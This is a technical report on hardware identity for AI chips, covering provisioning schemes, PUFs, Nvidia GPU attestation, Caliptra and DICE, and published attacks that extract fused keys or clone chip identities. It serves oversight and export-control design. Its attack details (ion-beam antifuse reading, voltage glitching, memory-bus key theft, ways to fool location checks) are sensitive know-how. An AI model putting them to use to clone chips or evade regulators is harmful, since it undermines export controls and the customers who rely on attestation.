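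In iPhones and Macs, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave holds a root key called the UID. Since the A9 chip, the Secure Enclave has generated the UID during manufacturing, and software running entirely inside the Secure Enclave has written it to the fuses, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see or store the key (Apple's *The Secure Enclave*). The random number generator uses the noise in ring oscillators, which differs at every reading, whereas a PUF uses the fixed mismatch between them. For remote checks, the Secure Enclave also generates an identity key pair. The factory collects the public key, and Apple's servers issue a certificate for it.

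The scheme fails if the key doesn't come from the chip. Estonia's contract with Gemalto for its national ID cards required each card to generate its own keys, and the private keys were never to leave the card. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) shows from an analysis of public certificates that Gemalto had generated some keys outside the cards. In several cases, different people's cards had the same private key, so the holders could impersonate each other. Investigators put the number of affected cards at 74,581, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. One investigator, Arne Ansper, thought the likely motive was speed, since a card could take minutes to generate a key. Gemalto denied any breach, and the police found no sign of misuse.

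The police had run the machines that updated the cards but had not known where the keys came from. The investigators could work this out only because RSA keys, the type on these cards, carry statistical traces of the software that made them. Many newer chips use elliptic-curve keys, which are much faster to generate, so a factory has less reason to cheat. But the public keys normally contain no such traces, so if a factory generated a different random key for each chip and kept a list of them, nobody could detect it from the certificates.

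A chip can also generate its own key badly. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found a flaw in a software library that Infineon supplied for its security chips. An RSA private key consists of two large primes, which should be unpredictable. Infineon's library, probably to save time, only produced primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is a known product of small primes and only k and a are random. In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has only 37 bits and a has 62, so 99 bits are unpredictable. For 2048-bit keys, the attack takes at most 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on 1,000 cores. It needs only the public key, so an attacker could clone the identity of a chip without ever touching it.

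Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including some with high-level security certifications. Infineon had provided only the compiled library for certification, without the source code.

A registry can catch a very poor generator by looking for duplicate public keys. If a generator had only 40 unpredictable bits, duplicates would probably appear within the first few million chips. With 64 bits, ten million chips would almost certainly have no duplicates, yet an attacker with a large data centre could still try every possible key. Evaluators therefore need the generator's design and raw output, not just a sample of finished keys.

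### A fused value that only one die can decrypt

The maker can also encrypt the fused key, so that someone who reads the fuses needs another secret to recover it. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* reports that Intel encrypts SGX's fused keys under a "global wrapping key" built into the processor's circuitry. This wrapping key is not unique to one chip, so anyone who obtains it can decrypt the fused keys of every processor that shares it. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* reports that the corresponding key for another Intel security component has already been compromised.

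A key from a PUF makes the encryption different on every die. Chip Security Notes' *Intel SGX*, a set of unsigned notes in Chinese, outlines one way to do this:

1. The chip derives a key from its PUF and encrypts it with the global wrapping key.
2. It sends the result to a key generation server, which decrypts it.
3. The server encrypts the chip's fuse key under the PUF key, and the factory burns the result into the fuses.
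4. At each later start, the chip rebuilds the PUF key and uses it to decrypt the fused value.

This protects the finished chip better than a global key alone, but adds little protection in the factory. The server holds both the fuse key and the PUF key, and anyone who records the exchange and later learns the global wrapping key can also decrypt both keys.

A safer version would have the chip generate a random key on the die, encrypt it under its PUF key and burn the result into its own fuses, exporting only its public key. An attacker with the finished chip would need both the fuse contents and the PUF reading to recover the key. But the key would be as fragile as the PUF. If the PUF drifts and the chip has to enrol again, it can't overwrite the old value, so the designer must reserve about 256 more fuses for each new enrolment.

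### A PUF still needs a certificate

If the chip seeds its key pair directly from a PUF, nobody has to inject or store a private key. Enrolment otherwise works almost the same way as with on-die generation. The chip exports its public key, and the appliance signs a certificate.

| Scheme | Where the key originates | Who could keep a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | HSM | Whoever controls the HSM |
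| On-die generation | Random number generator on the chip | Nobody, if the generator and its software are sound |
| PUF-wrapped, with a key server | Key server | The server's operator, or someone who recorded the exchange and has the global key |
| PUF-wrapped on the die | Random number generator on the chip | Nobody, on the same condition |
| PUF as seed | Variation in the die | Nobody, if the PUF is unpredictable enough and its software sound |

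In every scheme, whoever controls the signing key decides which public keys are accepted as belonging to genuine chips. A PUF can't help here, because nobody knows what its output should be before enrolment. An employee of the test house could connect a laptop in place of the chip and submit a public key generated on the laptop. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* considers a similar attack, in which the test facility copies a chip's ID during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. The 2025 paper proposes placing the chip physically inside an HSM for the whole procedure and encrypting its communication with the registry.

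OpenTitan relies on the authentication tag instead, so a genuine die must hold a secret before it gets an identity. OpenTitan does not publish how the chip and the appliance come to share this secret. If it were part of the circuit, the foundry could recover it from the layout. If a tester wrote it into the fuses, the tester's operator might see it. Combining one secret of each kind would protect against either company acting alone, which may be why OpenTitan assumes that the foundry and the test house don't collude. This assumption needs scrutiny for AI chips, because TSMC both makes the dies and does much of the advanced packaging.

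### Extra chips and fake chips

Factories can also cheat with real dies. A foundry might run more wafers than the designer ordered, or a test house might report working chips as faulty and sell them. Suppose an order of 1,000 wafers produces 60,000 large dies, of which 70% work. If the test house hides 1% of the working ones, it keeps 420 chips, and the reported yield falls only from 70% to 69.3%, which is less than yields vary for innocent reasons.

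Certificates limit the value of those chips. The designer can set the HSM to sign one certificate per device ID, only for IDs on an approved list, and only up to the size of the order. IDs based on wafer coordinates make it easier to notice a second certificate for the same die. Caliptra has a "scrap" state for faulty chips that erases the secrets in their fuses, and the designer can also demand the dies back and count them. If a fake certificate gets through, the designer can revoke it once someone notices.

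This works well against counterfeits, because a buyer can reject a chip without a valid certificate. Export controls are harder to protect, because a smuggler wants an uncertified chip that still trains models. Such a chip would never appear in the regulator's records, so nobody would ask where it was. A chip should therefore be unable to do useful work until it has been through personalisation.

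Caliptra and OpenTitan dies start out locked, which would stop a thief who stole a wafer. The lock is a weaker barrier to the foundry, because Caliptra's first unlock token is a constant in the netlist. A dishonest foundry would still have to get past the later stages and hide its use of scarce production capacity. It would also have to get high-bandwidth memory from other companies, because AI chips need it packaged with the dies.

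*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes closer oversight of the factories that make security processors for AI chips. Its measures include on-site overseers, background checks, tamper-evident packaging between facilities, and randomly selected samples for outside researchers to attack. To insert a backdoor, someone would have to compromise several manufacturing machines, the random selection and a testing facility without being noticed. Sampling is less useful against overproduction, because a chip that never entered the records can't be drawn as a sample. Overseers would also have to count wafers and scrap.

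Apple already subjects some of its provisioning to outside scrutiny. It published a SOC 3 report, a standard type of audit, on the security of the provisioning system for its AI servers (Apple, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*, Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud machines in that fleet. The ledger makes it hard to add or remove a machine unnoticed, but it can't show that a machine was genuine when it was first recorded.

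### Does a PUF make production cheaper or safer?

In *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs*, the industry analyst Bryon Moyer argues that a PUF reduces costs by making a secure manufacturing environment unnecessary. Moyer imagines a company that saves money by loading IDs into its chips in an ordinary factory. When the chips first connect to the internet, several have the same ID, and the company can't tell which one is real. With a PUF, no factory could load the same number into two chips.

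That argument is right about secrecy, but a factory that can't copy a PUF key may still be able to get a fake chip certified, so the designer still needs an HSM for signing, a way to recognise genuine dies, and a reliable count. Generating the key on the die also avoids injecting a secret, and unlike a PUF it needs no helper data or error correction. Compared with injection, a PUF does save the work of generating, transporting and protecting private keys, and Bijnens and van der Leest add that it uses standard SRAM, which needs no separate qualification. No independent cost comparison appears to be public. The savings matter most for cheap sensors and microcontrollers. An AI processor sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so even several dollars per chip for secure provisioning would hardly affect its price.

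Vendors' security claims need similar care. Bijnens and van der Leest stress that a PUF holds no key when the power is off. This is an advantage over a plain fused key, but only after the chip has left the factory. PUFsecurity, which sells antifuses, says that a programmed antifuse, unlike an eFuse, leaves no trace visible to an electron microscope. But Zonenberg and colleagues recovered data from antifuses in a finished 40-nanometre microcontroller. Synopsys supplied that antifuse design and also sells the PUF that Bijnens and van der Leest recommend, so a buyer may hear both the PUF claim and the antifuse claim from the same company.

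## What identity do current AI chips carry, and how is it checked?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the best-documented AI chips, use fused keys. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100, keeps the public key for the chip's certificate, and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. The keys are 384-bit elliptic-curve keys. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives a similar account of the newer Blackwell GPUs and adds that the chip never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host computer.

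Neither account explains where the key comes from. If Nvidia had copies to destroy, a machine in the factory probably generated the key or at least held it for a while, as in the injection scheme. A buyer has to trust Nvidia's claim that no copy survived.

The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU to support this kind of check, and its root of trust is on the GPU die. The previous generation, Ampere, relied on a separate microcontroller to check its firmware. An identity on the die is better evidence for a regulator because someone could move a separate security chip to another board.

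### One check from start to finish

Nvidia designed the check for Confidential Compute, its product for cloud customers who don't want to rely on the data centre's operator. The customer works in a virtual machine, an isolated share of the server that the CPU protects from the operator. The operator first has to switch the GPU into confidential mode and reset it. According to Nertney, the check then runs roughly as follows.

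1. The GPU's driver, which runs in the virtual machine, opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The two agree on a secret session key by Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if someone records every message. The messages follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for components that have to identify themselves to each other.
2. Nvidia's attestation software picks a random challenge of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
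3. The GPU puts the challenge into a report together with its measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and security settings. It signs the report with an attestation key that it derives at each full reset. The fused identity key signs only a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The software sends the report, the certificates and the challenge to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which runs in the cloud.
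5. NRAS follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key to the identity key, and from there through one or more intermediate certificates to Nvidia's root certificate. It asks a revocation service whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of them, then tests the signature on the report.
6. NRAS fetches the reference values, which are the measurements that Nvidia publishes for each GPU model and software version. It checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the report.
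7. NRAS returns a signed result. The customer tests that signature and decides whether to trust the GPU with any data.

NRAS also rejects a challenge it has already processed for the same GPU in the past 24 hours. However, each server keeps its own list of challenges in memory, so a different server might accept a repeated one. The customer's main protection is to compare the challenge in the result with the one it chose. A regulator would also have to choose its own challenge, because the attestation software would run on the chip owner's computer.

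The intermediate certificates limit the damage if a factory's signing key leaks. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* describes a separate issuing authority for each manufacturing facility, covering the security chips in the switch trays that connect the GPUs in a rack. Nvidia could then revoke one facility's certificates without affecting the others.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security firm CENSUS, tested the check on H100s in Google's cloud. The main steps worked as expected, but the GPU's report doesn't show whether the driver is genuine. The driver runs on the CPU, so the customer has to check the CPU separately. This matters less to a regulator who only wants to identify the GPU, because a malicious driver couldn't sign a false report without the key, though it could block, delay or relay the GPU's signed report.

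### Which steps need Nvidia?

The GPU can sign a report without contacting anyone. Checking the report depends on Nvidia to some degree, because Nvidia runs NRAS, the revocation service and the service that distributes reference values (Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* shows how they fit together). Customers can replace NRAS with a verifier on their own computers, such as the one Intel offers as part of its attestation service, but a local verifier still gets its reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. A site with no internet connection can use stored copies of both, but these may be out of date.

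A regulator who only wants to identify the chip that produced a response does not need the full check. Anyone with Nvidia's root certificate can verify the certificate chain and the signature offline. The revocation query reveals a stolen key only after someone notices the theft and reports it to Nvidia. Comparing the chip's measurements with the reference values shows whether it is running approved firmware, which matters if older firmware has a flaw that leaks keys.

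Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, before the customer hands over any secrets. But a regulator who wants to know whether a chip is still in Tokyo, for example, has to repeat the challenge for as long as the chip is in use.

### What the check reveals

Nvidia states that NRAS collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity and certificates. It deletes them once it no longer needs them to run the service, keep it secure or fix problems. An IP address gives a rough location, so Nvidia could often estimate where a GPU is when its user runs the check, unless the user routes the connection through another network. Nvidia could also notice the same identity connecting from two distant places within minutes, which would suggest a clone. But an owner who had smuggled a GPU abroad and left a clone in its place could keep the real GPU from ever contacting Nvidia.

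The customer receives the signed result. The fields listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include:

- the GPU's unique ID and model
- its driver and firmware versions
- whether its debugging functions are on
- whether the challenge matched
- whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate, and why.

No field gives the chip's location or owner. Because the ID doesn't change, two customers who rent a GPU at different times could compare results and discover that they had used the same one.

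### A new key for every version of the firmware

The H100 has a permanent identity key and an attestation key that it derives at each reset. Many other chips take this further and derive a new key at every stage of start-up. The common standard is DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) specifies the first step, in which the chip combines a unique device secret with a hash of the first firmware it will run. Later stages can repeat the step:

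next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next firmware).

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret as well as a message. Nobody can work backwards from its output to the secret.

Before a stage starts the next one, it generates a key pair from the new secret and signs a certificate containing the new public key and the hash of the next stage's firmware. Then it hides its own secret and hands over control. A verifier who reads the certificates in order can see which firmware ran at each stage. Malicious firmware can't avoid detection by reporting a different hash, because the previous stage has already signed the true one.

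This limits the damage from software flaws. Suppose version 7 of a chip's firmware has a bug that lets the owner read the last key in the chain. The owner copies the key and its certificates to a laptop, which can then answer challenges as if it were the chip. The maker fixes the bug in version 8, and verifiers stop accepting version 7. The laptop's certificate contains the hash of version 7, so they reject it, and the owner can't calculate the version 8 key from the version 7 key. If the owner had extracted the device secret instead, they could calculate the key for any future version and keep the laptop working as a clone.

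Whether an old driver or firmware version is rejected depends on the verifier. Nvidia can revoke the certificate for a set of reference values. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that the corresponding driver or firmware is then no longer usable and that users must switch to another version.

Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* documents a full six-level DICE chain for ConnectX-9, a network chip. The first three certificates are part of the device's firmware image, and Nvidia writes the fourth into protected memory during manufacturing. The chip generates the last two at every start. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the main firmware. Nvidia's GPUs may work similarly, since NRAS checks that a firmware ID in the GPU's certificate matches the report, but Nertney doesn't explain what goes into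 the GPU's attestation key.

### How Caliptra protects its device secret

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, publishes the kind of detail that Nvidia leaves out. It is a block of about a quarter of a square millimetre that designers can add to a larger chip, and it generates its chain of keys in less than 200 milliseconds. CHIPS Alliance (2024) publishes the specification, now at version 2.0, which defines these keys:

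| Key | What goes into it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Factory identity | Device secret | Never |
| Owner identity | Device secret and random bits that the owner adds | When the owner burns new bits into the fuses |
| First-firmware key | All of the above, a hash of the first firmware and the chip's security state | When that firmware or state changes |
| Main-firmware key | All of the above and a hash of the main firmware | With any firmware update |

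The chip's fuses hold an encrypted 512-bit seed for the device secret. The hardware decrypts the seed only when the chip starts from a complete power-off, uses it to derive the factory identity, and immediately erases the decrypted copy. The chip's unchangeable boot code can use the factory key but can't read it, and later firmware can neither read nor use it. The hardware clears the secrets before the debugging port opens.

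The key that decrypts the seed can be a secret built into the circuit of every chip of the same model, or it can come from a PUF. The specification states a preference for the PUF in a footnote. The reason is clear from its threat analysis, which assumes that attackers will recover any shared secret by taking a chip apart, and that the secret will be worthless within a number of quarters. It would then protect the fuses no better than a leaked global wrapping key like Intel's, whereas a PUF key is different on every chip.

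A PUF also needs helper data, and Caliptra has a provisional way to load it from outside the chip at start-up, for example from flash memory. The chip adds a hash of this data to its measurements, so a verifier could notice a change. The hash would not stop an owner from editing the helper data to learn about the PUF, because that attack requires only watching whether the chip recovers its key. According to the specification, the security of this option is still being analyzed, and a later version may remove it.

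Caliptra's threat model excludes laboratory attacks that open the package or remove layers of the chip, so the secret is not guaranteed to be safe from them. The specification calls for designers to shield the fuses well enough that reading them destroys the chip, but it leaves the physical design to them. Two chips that both contain Caliptra may therefore differ greatly in how well they resist extraction. NCC Group (2023) audited early versions of the boot code and firmware, and the developers fixed every problem it found, but a code audit doesn't test how well a finished chip protects its fuses.

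### What is known about other makers' chips?

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra. Its specification calls it a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning that the companies have committed to building it into future products. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicts that every chip from the four founders will include it. Neither source names an AI accelerator that contains it. AMD's "server silicon" could mean only its CPUs, and Google's "cloud silicon" could mean chips other than its TPUs, the accelerators it uses for AI.

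| Maker | What it has documented | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, GPUs | A fused private key and a certificate in each H100; a fused key in Blackwell | Where the key was generated, and whether it is encrypted in the fuses |
| Nvidia, network chips | A DICE chain in ConnectX-9 | How the chip stores its device secret |
| AMD | A commitment to Caliptra in server chips; a PUF in its Versal configurable chips | Whether its Instinct GPUs have either |
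| Google and Microsoft | A commitment to Caliptra in their own cloud chips | Which chips, and whether a PUF encrypts the seed |
| Intel | Fused keys in its server CPUs | Whether its Gaudi accelerators have a similar key |

The Versal family is the closest of these to an AI chip with a PUF, because some of its chips include AI circuits. But AMD uses the PUF there to encrypt a key that protects the start-up files, not to prove the chip's identity to a remote party. Nvidia has designed and patented PUFs, but it mentions only fuses in its accounts of the H100 and Blackwell. A maker could also use a PUF to encrypt a fused key and publicly describe only the fuses. The documents therefore support the claim that Nvidia's GPUs have fused keys, but not that no AI accelerator contains a PUF.

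Amazon, Intel and Huawei did not help found Caliptra, so its spread is weak evidence of what identity their accelerators carry. Amazon's Trainium servers do have a separate security chip, part of a system called Nitro. An identity held in that chip belongs to the server, but a regulator tracking accelerators needs one that stays with the die.

Intel keeps a copy of one of the two root keys in each of its CPUs. CENSUS points out that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies the CPU's attestations. Intel could therefore sign a false report that would pass every check, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. Nvidia can't do the same with an existing GPU's key if it really destroys its copies, but it could still issue a valid certificate for a key that isn't in any GPU. A government that doesn't trust the maker would need its own list of public keys, recorded from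 chips it had examined.

### Can a maker replace a compromised key?

A maker can issue a new certificate for an old key at any time, but this doesn't help if someone has copied the key. Nvidia can revoke the certificate of a compromised GPU, and its *API Documentation* describes a service that reports in real time whether a device's certificate is still valid. Revocation invalidates the identity of both the clone and the real chip, so an honest owner whose chip's key had leaked from the factory would have a working GPU that could no longer prove its identity.

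The Caliptra specification says that the factory identity is not renewable. Its certificate runs until the end of the year 9999. The owner identity is meant to reduce dependence on the factory identity. When a new chip arrives, the buyer has it burn up to 256 additional random bits into its fuses and records the resulting public key. Someone who stole the device secret from the factory can't calculate the new key without those bits.

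A regulator could do the same before a chip is exported, and would then no longer depend on the factory's secrecy. A thief with the device secret could register a false owner identity instead, so the regulator would need to have the chip in hand or use a connection that the thief can't control. The method doesn't protect against the owner, because the additional bits are in the same kind of fuses as the device secret, and an owner with the equipment to read one can probably read the other. The fuses also provide only a few slots, which may already be full when someone buys the chip second-hand.

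New standards will make it easier to add identities later. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists two talks on this at an October 2026 conference of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. In one, engineers from Google and AMD describe how a device can generate a new key pair and sign a request that ties the new public key to its current identity and firmware. The data centre's operator can then issue its own certificate. Early users can do this through vendor-specific SPDM messages, and the group expects it to become part of SPDM 1.5. In the other, Microsoft engineers describe how to generate a fresh chain of certificates from secrets inside the chip without using many more fuses.

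Support for customer-added certificates varies even among Nvidia's products. ConnectX-9 has room for them, while Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that the company's separate security chips accept only certificates from Nvidia.

All these methods work best before a key is stolen. The verifier trusts a request for a new identity only because the old key signed it, so a thief with the old key can sign a request for a key of their own. The verifier would then receive two valid requests from the same identity and couldn't tell which came from the chip. Generating new keys from the chip's internal secrets has the same problem if the thief has those secrets too. After a full compromise, somebody has to examine the chip in person and record a new key that doesn't depend on anything the thief knows.

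A PUF doesn't avoid this problem. The chip can enrol again to get a different key, but an attacker who has read the PUF's bits can combine them with the new helper data, which is public, and compute the new key.

### Can the identity move to post-quantum signatures?

A large enough quantum computer could calculate an elliptic-curve private key from the public key, which is in the certificate. An owner with access to such a computer could clone a chip without opening it. Nobody has built one, but a fused key has to stay secret for as long as the chip is in use.

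Caliptra 2.0, which CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) dates to April 2025, added a second signature to each certificate. One signature uses the elliptic-curve scheme and the other uses ML-DSA-87, a standard scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The chip derives both private keys from the same device secret, but the derivation works only in one direction, so a quantum attacker who recovered the elliptic-curve key could not use it to find the device secret or the ML-DSA-87 key.

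A chip whose fuses hold only an elliptic-curve private key can't be upgraded in this way. New firmware could use the fused key as a seed for an ML-DSA key, but the quantum attacker would calculate the fused key from the public key in its certificate and repeat the derivation. The chip would need an independent seed, from either another fused secret or a PUF. It would also have to switch to the new key while its old signature could still prove its identity.

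Nertney mentions only the elliptic-curve key in the H100, though the chip may have other secrets that Nvidia hasn't described. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* also lists elliptic-curve signatures as the only option for the components of the GB200 switch tray, which is part of the Blackwell generation. It's therefore uncertain whether existing Nvidia GPUs can move to post-quantum identities, and a regulator planning a scheme to last ten years or more should ask.

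The new signatures are also much larger. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 bytes for the elliptic-curve one. Caliptra's designers recommend storing the signature on the factory certificate in fuses so that the chip can always reconstruct the certificate. An ML-DSA-87 signature would take up about 37 kilobits, but eFuse memories rarely exceed 4 kilobits. The maker can store the signature in flash memory or an online registry instead, since a certificate isn't secret and the maker can replace a lost one from a copy.

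## Can a fused key be taken out of a finished chip?

An owner who wants to copy a GPU's fused key can either read the fuses in a laboratory or make the working chip reveal the key. Researchers have used both methods on other kinds of chip, often for less than the price of one GPU. No published attack appears to have extracted the identity key of an AI chip.

### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

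Zonenberg and colleagues at the security firm IOActive attacked the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller that TSMC makes for Raspberry Pi in a 40-nanometre process. Raspberry Pi had offered a prize to anyone who could extract a 128-bit secret from the chip's OTP memory, a Synopsys antifuse design. Programming an antifuse makes a breach in an oxide layer that may be only a nanometre thick, and the breach is too small for a scanning electron microscope to show.

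For this reason, many people believed antifuses were safe even from a well-equipped laboratory. Synopsys advertised that an antifuse's state was "virtually impossible to detect", and some academic papers made similar claims. Zonenberg and colleagues know of a security-testing firm that assumed attackers could easily read flash memory, ROM and eFuses, but not antifuses.

The IOActive team relied on the fact that a programmed bit conducts, rather than trying to see the breach. They removed the package and the wiring above the memory, then scanned the exposed contacts with a focused ion beam. The instrument fires charged gallium atoms at a surface and forms an image from the electrons they knock out. The beam also leaves positive charge on each contact. If the bit is 1, the charge leaks away through the breach and the contact looks bright. If it is 0, the charge stays and pulls the electrons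 back before they reach the detector, so the contact looks dark. Engineers already used this effect, called passive voltage contrast, to find defects in chips, but nobody had published its use on antifuses.

The team needed two practice chips and about three days to work out which contact belonged to which bit. After that, a target chip took about a day of preparation and a few hours on the instrument. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on the same attack, estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method and then one to two days per chip. A focused ion beam costs several hundred thousand dollars, but some universities rent one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator.

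The simple form of the attack can't fully separate neighbouring rows of memory, because two cells share each contact, and the contact looks bright if either holds a 1. If the neighbouring row is blank, the image shows the key directly. Zonenberg and colleagues expect this to be common on the RP2350, because the chip sets access permissions one memory page at a time, so designers will often give a key its own page.

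If the neighbouring row holds another random key, only about a quarter of the contacts are dark, and each of those reveals a 0 in both keys. For a 256-bit key, this reveals about 64 bits. Each of the other 192 bits has a two-thirds chance of being a 1, which leaves about 176 bits of uncertainty. The white paper suggests that an attacker could sometimes guess what the image doesn't show, but guessing would not work here.

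Users of the RP2350 can exploit this limit by writing the opposite of each key bit into the neighbouring cell, so every contact looks bright. IOActive expects that an attacker could get around this defence by disabling one of the two rows with the ion beam, but has not tried it.

The alternative is to photograph each breach by transmission electron microscopy, which requires a very thin slice through the cell. One commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues slightly over $3,000 per slice. At one bit per slice, reading a 256-bit key would cost about $770,000. Several adjacent bits may fit in one slice, and the team estimated the total at more than half a million dollars. They read 4,096 bits, as 2,048 pairs, with the ion beam in about an hour.

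eFuses are easier to read than antifuses. Once the layers above them are gone, an ordinary scanning electron microscope shows which ones have blown. Nvidia doesn't say which kind of fuse holds its GPU keys, so a regulator can't assume that reading them is as hard as reading an antifuse.

### The chip doesn't survive

The ion-beam attack removes wiring that the chip needs to work. This did not matter in the contest, where the aim was to extract a secret, but a smuggler needs the chip to keep working. If the owner of the Tokyo chip reads its key this way, the cheap computer in Tokyo can answer every challenge, but there is no working chip left to send to Shanghai. Destroying a second chip to read its key doesn't help, because that key belongs to a different identity.

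If every chip has its own key, the attacker also gets only one attempt at each, because a mistake in polishing loses that key for good. The white paper notes that a chip may be damaged during preparation and that a real attacker would probably buy several. The spares help only if they all hold the same secret, such as a key for decrypting firmware.

To hide smuggled chips, an attacker needs to extract the key without destroying the chip, so a destructive attack on a single chip is more useful for other kinds of fraud. For example, someone could sell a supposedly protected cloud service and use the stolen identity to convince customers that their data was on a genuine GPU.

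### Disturbing a chip while it runs

Fault injection can leave the chip intact. The attacker disturbs it at a chosen moment, for example with a dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light, so that it skips a check or misreads a value. The RP2350 has detectors meant to catch such disturbances, but *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks that broke its secure boot, the check that lets only approved firmware run. Between them, the attacks reactivated disabled processor cores and debugging ports, started unapproved firmware and gave access to protected data. Zonenberg and colleagues mention that another contestant's fault attack also extracted the contents of the fuses.

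A similar attack has worked on a data-centre GPU die, although it did not extract a key. Nvidia used the GA100 die in the A100, an AI accelerator, and the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card with much of its memory and many functions disabled. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, found that a voltage fault on this die lets its owner blow arbitrary fuses. Kate turned an 8-gigabyte mining card into an 80-gigabyte one that ran about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100, because more of its computing units were switched on.

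*An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the cost at $8 in its headline. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that other owners have repeated the result with a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a board built around the RP2350.

Kate reports changing fuses but not reading an identity key, and the A100 predates the remote identity check that Nvidia introduced with the H100. But the attack shows that hobby equipment can interfere with a large GPU's fuse system and leave the GPU working. If a newer chip had the same weakness, its owner might at least be able to ruin its identity key on purpose and claim that it failed by accident. It is not publicly known whether any newer chip has this weakness.

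Two other attacks on the same card targeted its firmware. Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, describes guessing the key that encrypts Nvidia's test firmware, a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant. The decrypted code contained a flaw that Krohn's team used to unlock the card. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Jon Pry of Arizona State University found a flaw in the GPU's security coprocessor in June 2026 and exploited it without touching the signing keys.

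Neither attack concerned a per-chip identity. However, an owner who controls firmware that is allowed to request signatures may not need to extract a key, because they could make the chip sign a false report. The chip would still have to be running somewhere.

### How Intel lost its fuse keys

The best-documented extractions of per-chip fuse keys come from Intel processors. Positive Technologies studied the security engine in Intel's chips. Each chip's fuses hold its own root keys, encrypted with a "fuse encryption key" that every chip of the same generation shares.

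Attackers could already get the encrypted root keys from some chips, for example by using a voltage fault to put the chip into a debugging mode. Positive Technologies then found a hardware flaw that exposed the fuse encryption key, and recovered it on two generations of low-cost processors, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. With that key, an attacker who has a chip's encrypted root keys can decrypt them, and no firmware update can make that chip trustworthy again.

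According to Mithril Security, Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies announced in August 2024 that both of SGX's fused root keys had been extracted, including the one that remote attestation relies on. Intel (2024) replied that the extracted key was still encrypted, and that breaking the encryption would compromise only that system.

Nineteen months later, on 31 March 2026, a Positive Technologies researcher announced the extraction of the global wrapping key, which encrypts SGX's fused keys, from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel (2026) says that the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh. Someone cloning another chip of these generations still has to get that chip's encrypted key, but the shared encryption no longer protects it.

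Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) says that the researchers had physical access and used flaws reported between 2017 and 2021, for which Intel had already provided fixes. It adds that the makers of the tested computers had skipped recommended steps at the end of manufacturing. This is a reasonable answer for an honest customer, who can install the fixes, but an owner who wants the key has no reason to install them and can look for a computer whose maker skipped the steps.

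A verifier can at least be suspicious of the whole product line. Intel has changed its attestation service so that results for the first affected platform cite the security advisory. This warns the verifier that some answers may come from clones, but doesn't show which ones.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A chip can also leak a key while using it. Intel's server CPUs create attestations with protected software, whose data passes through ordinary memory modules in encrypted form. To support large memories, Intel chose deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory traffic can't read a value directly but can recognise it when it appears at that address again.

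In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records this traffic. Their set-up cost less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They first matched encrypted values to entries in a table that the signing software uses, then recovered the private key by watching which entries the software looked up during a single signature. The key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's service rated as trusted. They could use the key to sign any attestation on any computer, and the original CPU still worked.

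This is the kind of extraction a smuggler needs, because it is cheap, can be repeated quickly and leaves the chip intact. But it works only if the private key influences data outside the chip and the attacker can reach the wires that carry that data.

### What this meant for GPU attestation

The keys extracted by TEE.fail belonged to CPUs, but The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that these keys can be used to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a news report that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from "all three chipmakers", meaning Intel, AMD and Nvidia, but this is true of Nvidia only in that limited sense.

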